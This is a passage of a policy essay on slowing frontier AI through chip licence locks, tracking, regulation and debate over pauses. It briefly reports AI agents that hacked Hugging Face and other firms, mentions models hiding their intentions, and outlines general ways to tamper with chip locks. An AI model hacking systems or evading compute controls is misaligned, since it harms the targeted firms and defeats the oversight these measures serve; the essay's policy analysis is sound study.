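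Limiting the connections between AI chips could restrict training while still allowing inference. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot only needs to receive and send a little text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips has fast connections within the group and a very slow connection to everything else, so it could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

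Ansari is more pessimistic because newer training methods need much less communication. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the methods can work at frontier scale. Nobody has worked out how slow the connection would have to be to prevent frontier training without also disrupting other scientific computing.

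FlexHEG puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, so it can count operations, save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip connects to. The parties can load new rules when their agreement changes. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Because the processor accounts for everything the chip does, an owner could also use it to show that no compute was left over for a secret run.

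The designers of FlexHEG are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security. Routing all the data through a second processor may also slow the chip, and Ansari found no published work on how much. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. According to Ansari, nobody had built the design or tested it against physical attacks by April 2026.

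### How an expiring licence would stop a training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and a developer wants to use 100,000 chips for a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second and needs a new licence every 30 days.

To renew its licence, the chip sends the licensing authority its identity, its meter reading and a new random number. The authority signs a licence that contains the number and an allowance of operations, enough for 30 days at full speed. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and starts using up the allowance. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, since staff can deliver the licence as a file.

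In each 30-day period, the 100,000 chips together do

10^5 × 10^15 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

After 90 days the run has used 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and another full allowance would take it over the limit. The authority can grant a smaller allowance for the remaining 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP or refuse to renew until the developer explains what it is doing.

If the authority refuses, the chips slow down. Ansari describes a design by the think tank RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses similar technology to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. At 1%, the developer's 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000, and the rest of the planned run would take about 39 years.

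Slowing the cluster to 1% speed would be very effective at enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but not MIRI's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP. The slowed cluster could still do a new run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so enforcing the lower limit would require the chips to stop completely. The developer would also keep the partly trained model, which might already be dangerous, and could continue training it on chips without the lock.

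The authority needs to know what the chips are doing. A meter alone can't disprove a developer's claim that they are serving customers, so licences need to be combined with signed proof or limits on linking chips. If some of the chips do serve customers, refusing to renew their licences cuts those customers off too. With 30-day licences, a developer that starts a forbidden run just after a renewal has up to 30 days before the authority can stop it by refusing the next one. Weekly licences would reduce this to seven days, but a fault in the renewal system would then cause trouble much sooner.

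### Why hardware might reduce the danger of enforcement

Under an ordinary ban, governments have to discover a forbidden run, agree that it is happening and then stop it. With an expiring licence, the run stops unless the authority renews the licence. A nervous government would probably find it easier to withhold a signature than to order a raid, and it could wait to sign until it was satisfied with the evidence.

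Inspectors would also learn less about the work. Scher and Thiergart note that a location check could reveal only the general area a chip is in, without anyone entering the building. Signed proof might confirm that a run stayed below a limit without exposing the code or data. Companies and armies should find this easier to accept than inspectors who read their files. However, inspectors who see less for themselves depend more on the hardware working as promised.

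Signed logs from AI chips could prevent some false alarms. A state accused of secret training could show the logs to its rival, whose analysts would then not have to guess from power use and satellite images. But the logs cover only registered chips, and states are likely to suspect each other of using hidden ones.

If a state did break the rules, the others could let its licences lapse before they considered anything more violent. This would destroy nothing, and they could reverse it within minutes. In a small precedent from 2022, Russian troops stole farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and took some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. But a country whose hospitals, power grid or air defences depended on AI chips might well treat a shutdown as an act of war.

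### The dispute over remote off switches

Many governments see a licence that foreigners can refuse to renew as a foreign-controlled off switch. Ansari considers remote disablement a matter for R&D on the technical side but politically speculative, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everyone else's infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors.

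One way to limit this power is to share it. Ansari describes a proposal that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If every government must approve each renewal, any one of them can shut down everybody's data centres by doing nothing. If licences renew automatically unless most of the governments object, no single government can shut down a rival's data centres, but a cheater with enough allies can keep its licences. There is no prototype of shared control, and its designers have not decided what happens if one government doesn't answer.

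Attackers would also have good reason to target the system. If they took down the authority's servers, each chip would keep running until its licence expired. If owners renewed 30-day licences on different dates, about a thirtieth of the chips would slow down each day, leaving some time for repairs. Stealing the authority's signing key would be worse for the slowdown, because the thief could issue unlimited licences. Splitting the key among several holders would make theft harder but would complicate every renewal.

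Rivals may suspect hidden access even where there is none. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. If a proposed tracking law caused this much suspicion, an actual licence lock would cause a lot more.

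FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source designs for the parts that enforce the rules, so that any government can look for hidden functions. That helps, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed the published design. Buyers would have to cut open a random sample of chips and compare them with the design, and they might still miss a well-hidden change. The designers concede that fully automatic checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

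### Old chips, altered chips and home-made chips

None of the chips already in data centres has a licence lock. New chips will gradually outnumber them, but better training methods could still make the old chips more useful. Suppose the world's total AI compute doubles each year and every new chip has the lock. After three years, the old chips provide only an eighth of the total. But if methods improve threefold a year, those chips can do 27 times as much effective training as they can today, so a run that now takes them 100 days would take less than four. Owners could add FlexHEG to old chips if the retrofit works. Governments could instead make owners register the chips and accept inspections, but that would bring back much of the intrusion that the hardware was supposed to avoid.

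Owners could also tamper with the lock. A company trying to get around the lock will mostly look for software flaws, and Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as allowing only firmware signed by the maker to run, can in principle stop such attacks. A well-funded group might disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment to make it accept a false licence. A state can open chips in a specialist laboratory and rewire them with an ion beam, but only one at a time, and at one chip a day, altering 100,000 chips would take more than 270 years. Ansari considers the more serious threat to be that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in that production run would then have it.

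Ansari concludes that the lock can be breakable, provided it makes cheating more expensive for companies than complying and leaves evidence when a state tampers with it. This seems right, but somebody then has to look for the evidence, and governments have to decide what to do about it.

A determined state could also make its own chips. Manufacturers would need a reason to add these features, and the United States and its allies can give them one now because so few firms make advanced chips. Ansari expects this leverage to weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one, as China builds up its chip industry and training spreads over more sites. If the features don't become common until 2032 to 2034, the United States and its allies could by then be unable to insist on them. China could still agree to put the same features in its own chips, but that would take a treaty.

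### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that does much less than the mechanisms researchers have proposed. Nvidia said when it presented the software in December 2025 that there was no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Customers could choose whether to use the tool's location check (Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). The tool verifies cryptographically that chips are running approved firmware, according to Converge Digest. It also collects data on how hard the chips are working, how much power they draw and the state of their links to each other. A usage meter would need similar data, but Fleet Intelligence collects it to help the operator and doesn't block anything. Nvidia has published the data-collection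 code, so customers can check what it gathers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its chip-location tool compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is around the low end of MIRI's estimate of how many H100s smugglers have brought into China. The tool's records feed audits by the US Commerce Department, according to the same article. Nvidia has not said when the rule starts, and according to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), it hasn't explained in detail whether customers must install the tool on older equipment. The Chinese report also told readers not to think of the software as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch. This reaction is calmer than the Chinese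 regulator's in 2025, but it comes from a news site, not the government.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In written testimony, he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Smugglers are unlikely to keep the tracking software running, so the tool is most useful when a chip stops reporting and an auditor asks its registered owner where it has gone.

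### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by location or by inventory checks. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills that restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance, but it was not yet law on 4 December.

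The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Ansari's near-term rating for software location checks supports the view that tracking is feasible, at least if it doesn't have to withstand a skilled attacker.

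The draft act offers three ways to comply: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chip itself. This fits Ansari's advice that governments should not pass laws that depend on technology nobody has built. But with these options, the act might lead to more paperwork and no new hardware. In any case, its purpose is to stop smuggling. The government would learn which country a chip is in, but the owner could still use the chip for a training run of any size.

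### Can a buyer refuse?

Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia made these decisions itself, though under heavy pressure from Congress. A provider that objects can still buy from another manufacturer, if it can find chips that are good enough. If a law required tracking from every manufacturer, the provider would have to accept it, go without the chips or buy smuggled ones.

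A chip-level limit is voluntary only if buyers have a real alternative. Ansari thinks companies that regulate themselves will effectively be unable to get features that require new hardware. Manufacturers have little reason to sell a chip that can stop working unless customers ask for one or a government requires it. Most realistic chip-level limits are closer to regulation or trade denial than to a pledge, though they need far less force than an air strike.

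Companies that had already agreed to a compute cap might ask for such chips themselves, because a lock would make their promises more believable. To keep the arrangement voluntary, the manufacturer could let an owner remove the lock after, say, 60 days' notice to the other companies. A company could still leave, but its rivals would have two months to respond before it could use those chips to exceed the cap.

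## Regulation that slows development step by step

Governments slow many technologies without banning them. A drug company has to run trials and wait for an agency to review the results, and an aircraft maker can't sell a new design until officials have certified it. Each requirement adds time or cost, and a company that ignores one faces a fine or a court order. AI regulation could work the same way, using powers that most governments already have.

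### How rules delay a single model

Suppose, using invented durations, that a developer trains a model for 150 days. On day 150, its researchers start using the model to help build the next one. After 30 days of in-house testing, the developer releases the first model to the public on day 180. The table shows how six rules, applied one at a time, would change those dates.

| Rule | Researchers can use the model | Public release |
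|---|---|---|
| None | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| Licence to train, after a 45-day review | Day 195 | Day 225 |
| 30-day outside test before release | Day 150 | Day 210 |
| Audit twice a year | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| Liability for damage | Day 150 | Day 222, by the company's own choice |
| 60-day wait before the model can do AI research | Day 210 | Day 180 |
| 20% tax on compute | Day 180 | Day 210 |

Only the licence can prevent the company from building the model. A model that fails the outside test stays off the market, but by then the company's researchers have been using it for two months. An audit causes no delay unless the auditors find a fault and someone can order the company to fix it. Under the tax, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a sixth less compute at any one time, so training takes 180 days. A richer developer can pay the tax and finish on schedule.

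Liability can give a company a financial reason to delay a release. Suppose the company estimates a 5% chance that its model will cause $20 billion of damage, which a court would make it pay. Six more weeks of testing would lower the chance to 2% and save it an expected $600 million. If the delay costs $500 million in sales, the company waits. But a court can't collect more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster costing trillions than one that would just bankrupt it.

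Many of these delays don't accumulate. If the developer trains its next model while outsiders test the current one, every release comes 30 days late, including the tenth, and capabilities advance as fast as before. Requiring developers to wait before using a model in research has a larger effect because each model helps to build the next. If a 60-day wait delays each successor by 30 days, the total delay after ten generations is 300 days. A licence can also cause repeated delays if the regulator wants to see how the last model behaved before approving another.

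### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in phases. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

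The enforcement powers escalate gradually. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with a company, and can make any promises it offers there legally binding. They can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

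A fine of three per cent of a year's turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. If the company's revenue has grown tenfold since the year it is based on, the fine equals about one day's revenue. A company might pay that to keep a lead over its rivals, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so the company can go ahead unless the Commission acts. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This notice may give officials some warning before training ends. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must address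 risks that include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model into service, and also systems built only for scientific research. But Pistillo argues that building a model into a tool for the company's own staff puts it into service, and that the exemption for science is too narrow to cover research aimed at better products. The Act also has geographical limits, so an American developer could probably stay outside it by keeping an internal model and the model's output away from its European offices.

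This gap matters because companies use their best models before anyone else does. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. METR estimated in early 2026 that the most capable internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. If the Act doesn't cover them, a company could accidentally let a model out during testing without breaking any rule on general-purpose models.

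### California and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer about internal use. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, publish their safety plans, and report serious incidents to the state. But California can't use the law to delay or block a model, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a frontier company can earn back in minutes or hours.

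Congress has passed no comparable law. Its members have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says one of them, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

Some federal proposals would also remove existing rules. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published the draft Great American AI Act, which would have auditors examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of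 state laws* (2026) said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The strongest draft with backing from party leaders comes from the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes negotiations between Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. This draft would override state AI laws too. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

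Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and have promised comprehensive legislation. A political scientist interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a federal law before 2029 probably needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

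### Amodei's proposals for law

Anthropic's position on regulation changed considerably during 2026. It had mainly supported transparency laws such as SB 53, because nobody knew which tests would reveal the real dangers. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules. He wanted an outside body to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

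The June plan dealt mainly with release. The five principles that Amodei published on 30 November extend to everything a frontier company does before that:

1. The company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed outside organisation tests the model. The government can block its release, its training or its internal use, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.
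3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh describes the fifth principle as a set of capability thresholds. A developer that reached one could not train or deploy a more capable model until its safety and security had improved to match.

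Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But a threshold of this kind could stop a company until its safety work caught up, which might take years. How much this differs from a pause depends on what counts as a matching improvement in safety, which Amodei's outline does not specify. Developers can count how many tasks a model completes, but they have no comparable score for whether it has hidden goals.

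| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it delay or block a model? | Does it reach training and internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Notice during development; internal use disputed |
| SB 53 | In force | No | Developers must manage the risks of internal use |
| Senate draft | In negotiation | Yes, at release | No such power reported |
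| Amodei's June plan | Proposal | Yes, at release | Only through the test for automated research |
| Amodei's November principles | Proposal | Yes, at every stage | Yes, both |

Amodei's June essay takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, so the maker has to wait if the agency is slow. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the company can proceed if the agency is slow. The power to block that Amodei proposes could follow either approach, depending on how Congress wrote the law. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, then kept it grounded for 20 months, which would be several generations of models for a frontier AI company.

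### Caps that rise and taxes that adjust

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. Felipe Calero therefore proposes instruments that a regulator can adjust as evidence comes in, though he is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable. The main ones are a cap on research compute and a tax that applies just below the cap.

The regulator could let the cap rise at a chosen rate. Suppose that without regulation, research compute and methods would each improve threefold a year, so effective compute would grow ninefold. If the cap rose by 50% a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. To hold growth to twofold, the regulator would have to shrink the cap by a third each year. In practice, the cap would probably slow methods too, by an amount the regulator would have to estimate. If the regulator expected methods to improve threefold a year but they actually improved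 fivefold, a cap rising by 50% a year would allow 7.5-fold growth instead of 4.5-fold.

Calero uses the hard cap for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and taxes for harms that grow gradually and that society can adapt to. A tax alone would be a weak defence against sudden dangers, because a developer that expects to dominate the world economy will pay almost any rate.

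To slow job losses, he suggests a separate tax on the use of AI models above a certain level of capability. It might have to be very high. If an AI agent does for $10 what a worker does for $40, a 100% tax raises the price to $20 and employers still switch. The tax would have to reach 300% to remove the difference. A given tax would have more effect on jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper. A tax on serving customers could also make a company's own research a more attractive use of its chips, which is one reason to combine it with the research cap.

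### What happened to nuclear power

American nuclear power shows that development of a technology can nearly stop without a ban. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, no company in the United States started building a power reactor that it later finished. Nobody had to search for secret reactors, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

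Regulation clearly contributed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, kept adding safety requirements and often applied them to half-built plants, so workers had to redo finished sections. Construction times rose from about six years to more than ten. The delay was expensive because a dollar borrowed at 12% interest becomes a debt of about $2 after six years and nearly $4 after twelve. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never entered commercial service because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

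But much of the decline had other causes. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year before 1973 and less than half as fast afterwards, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Orders fell mostly before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the decline. High interest rates would also have hurt such expensive projects under any rules.

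Engineers at MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from engineering, supervision and other expenses beyond the reactor hardware. Safety rules may have caused some of that extra work, so their share of the increase is hard to isolate. France built more than 50 reactors in about two decades, helped by standard designs and a state-owned utility, so safety regulation doesn't always stop construction. In the United States, weak demand probably began the slump in nuclear construction, and regulation made it deeper and longer.

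The slump also led to deaths, because utilities burned more coal than they would have with more reactors, and coal smoke kills many people. A slowdown in AI could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances, as Bostrom's arithmetic implies.

### Why AI may be harder to slow

A utility that gave up on a reactor could build a coal plant and sell the same electricity, but an AI company that gives up on a frontier model has nothing equivalent to sell, and demand for AI is growing quickly. Regulators also had much more time to review reactors. A two-year review adds a fifth to a ten-year construction project, but in AI it would outlast several generations of models.

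Secrecy is the bigger difference between nuclear power and AI. A company or an army could gain a decisive advantage from a hidden training run, whereas a hidden power station would be useless, because it has to connect to the grid and its electricity offers no special advantage over rivals. Nuclear weapons are a closer match in this respect, and governments have used inspections, sanctions and air strikes to control their spread. Ordinary regulation can hold back companies that want to make money legally, as it has in the nuclear power industry, but we can't infer much from this about a state that wants AI for its security.

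Some features of AI make regulation easier. Very few companies can afford frontier training, and they depend on a handful of chip suppliers. A long slowdown might also undermine itself less than the overhang argument suggests, because investors and talented researchers would move to other fields, and methods would improve more slowly.

### Incumbents, delay and foreign rivals

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June plan would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Compliance does take a larger share of small companies' budgets. A $50 million testing programme is 0.1% of a $50 billion budget and half of a $100 million one. Amodei's November principles avoid most of this problem by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which need billions of dollars for chips anyway. Limiting the leaders'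 speed also helps the companies behind them catch up. The greater danger is that the leaders will shape the tests to suit their own models, since they know most about how such tests work.

There is more evidence for the complaint that law arrives too late. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not penalise the makers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. A later amendment delayed the rules for some high-risk uses until December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

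Amodei links this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He waited until 2026 to ask for binding rules because earlier ones might have targeted the wrong risks. That fear was reasonable, but the delay means Congress is starting when, by his own account, AI is already speeding up its own development. Legislators could save time by granting an agency the powers now and letting it set the thresholds later, although this would give it a great deal of discretion.

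Regulation could also push development abroad. A company can't escape the EU's rules by moving its headquarters, but it can stop selling in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. That reduces Europeans' access without slowing the frontier. An American law would have more effect, because most of the leading developers are American and Congress could bind them wherever they train. The history of nuclear power also gives some hope that other countries wouldn't advance the frontier on their own. They kept building reactors after the American slump, but mostly of types designed before 1970. An experimental reactor in China, for example, is based on one that an American laboratory ran in the 1960s.

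China is the harder case, because its companies are close behind. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If the legal wait delays each model by 30 days and American companies build two models a year, they lose two months of their lead each year. A lead of six to twelve months would then last three to six years, or longer if Chinese developers slow down too.

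Amodei would protect the lead with strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and action against *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). With these measures, the United States would lose less by slowing its own development. But they work by denying trade to China, so his mild rules for American companies depend on harsher ones for China.

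## Whether any slowdown can avoid coercion

Several critics of pausing expect every slowdown, including Amodei's, to eventually rely on coercion somewhere. They think governments will either let a soft slowdown fail or keep tightening it until it becomes the coercive regime its designers wanted to avoid.

### Belrose's two objections

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for a 2023 debate on pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose says she thinks a global pause is unlikely ever to do what its supporters want. If one did, she thinks the institutions enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

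Belrose's first objection is that any country could gain a great deal of money and military power by refusing to sign an agreement to pause, or by signing and cheating. Supporters would have to convince every capable government that the danger justified giving this up. She doesn't find the ban on chemical weapons encouraging, because advanced AI would be far more useful than poison gas. She therefore expects only some Western countries would pause. Researchers there could secretly train models on rented computers abroad, and the least careful researchers would join foreign companies. The pausing countries might also go to war to stop the others getting ahead.

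Some of these predictions are hard to reconcile, since a government worried enough to bomb a foreign data centre would probably also stop its own researchers from renting one. A commenter complained that Belrose had ignored pauses meant to last only until governments agree on stronger international rules, which she says she supports.

The two objections also weaken each other. Suppose a campaign for a pause has a 5% chance of producing a global regime strong enough to work, and such a regime has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The campaign then adds a 1% risk of permanent tyranny. If Belrose is right that a working global pause is very unlikely, the added risk is even smaller, and the main danger is a pause that fails.

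### Matthew Barnett's argument, premise by premise

For the second objection, Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, from the same debate. Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society will legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. His argument has five main premises:

1. **A temporary pause tends to continue.** Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a rule that demands proof may never be satisfied. The overhang also makes ending the pause more frightening each year. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out.
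2. **The reward for breaking the pause is enormous.** A country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the reward is much smaller.
3. **Only a very strong global authority could therefore maintain a long pause.** This would probably mean a world government, and creating one might require war against countries that refused to join.
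4. **Training eventually becomes cheap.** Going by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett thinks about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much compute cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase.
5. **The authority would have to watch nearly everyone.** Researchers can improve training methods with small experiments and publish them online, so the authority would need to police what people write as well as what they build.

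Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He also fears the damage would outlast the pause. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and people who grew up under a surveillance regime might likewise keep its habits.

His own examples leave the first premise in doubt. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the 2014 American pause on funding some risky virus research also ended. The bans on human cloning have lasted, but they count against the third premise, because countries have kept them for decades without a world government. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, an ordinary Chinese court sent him to prison. But cloning a person doesn't make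 a country rich or win a war, so the second premise is the important one. If governments come to see advanced AI as more dangerous than profitable, they will have much less reason to cheat.

Barnett argued against an indefinite pause. He was quite unsure about a brief one, and sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems and to compulsory liability insurance. His argument therefore applies to a softer measure only if that measure is likely to turn into a long ban.

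### Hanson on regulators that keep expanding

In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson calls the word "pause" misleading. He sees little reason to expect a breakthrough in controlling AI soon, so he thinks regulation that lasts as long as regulators are worried could last a very long time.

Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. A regulator that wants to control every system of a given power must therefore cover more companies and countries each year, and eventually more kinds of hardware. No clear line separates AI from other software, and regulatory agencies tend to expand even when technology and public opinion are stable. Hanson fears that an AI agency could end up regulating most software and computers.

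He considers a milder design that regulates only the most powerful systems at any given time and lets everyone else build what the leaders built earlier. Even this regulation would have to expand if it held the leaders back much, because more developers would catch up with them. It would also need authority over many nations, but the world has mostly given global regulators only weak powers.

Hanson accepts that a bad enough danger can justify unreliable and damaging remedies. His argument is strongest against an agency with a vague mandate to prevent harm from AI. It applies less to a law that covers only training runs above a stated size and requires a new vote to lower the threshold.

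### Why a fixed level of protection needs a falling threshold

The critics' arguments share a mechanism. Suppose a government wants to prevent anyone from training a model with a certain dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

required threshold = original threshold ÷ *r*^*t*

The table starts from a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. As before, it assumes that an H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second.

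| Years from now | Threshold if needs fall threefold a year (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in a year | H100s if needs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3,500 | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1,200 | 32 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 390 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130 | 1, in about four months |

In the threefold case, the threshold falls by a factor of 243 in five years. At 2025 prices, the chips for a forbidden run would cost about $1 billion at first and $4 million after five years, an amount many universities could afford. By the second year, the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. After about seven years, someone could do the run in a year on 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues admit that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer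 computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

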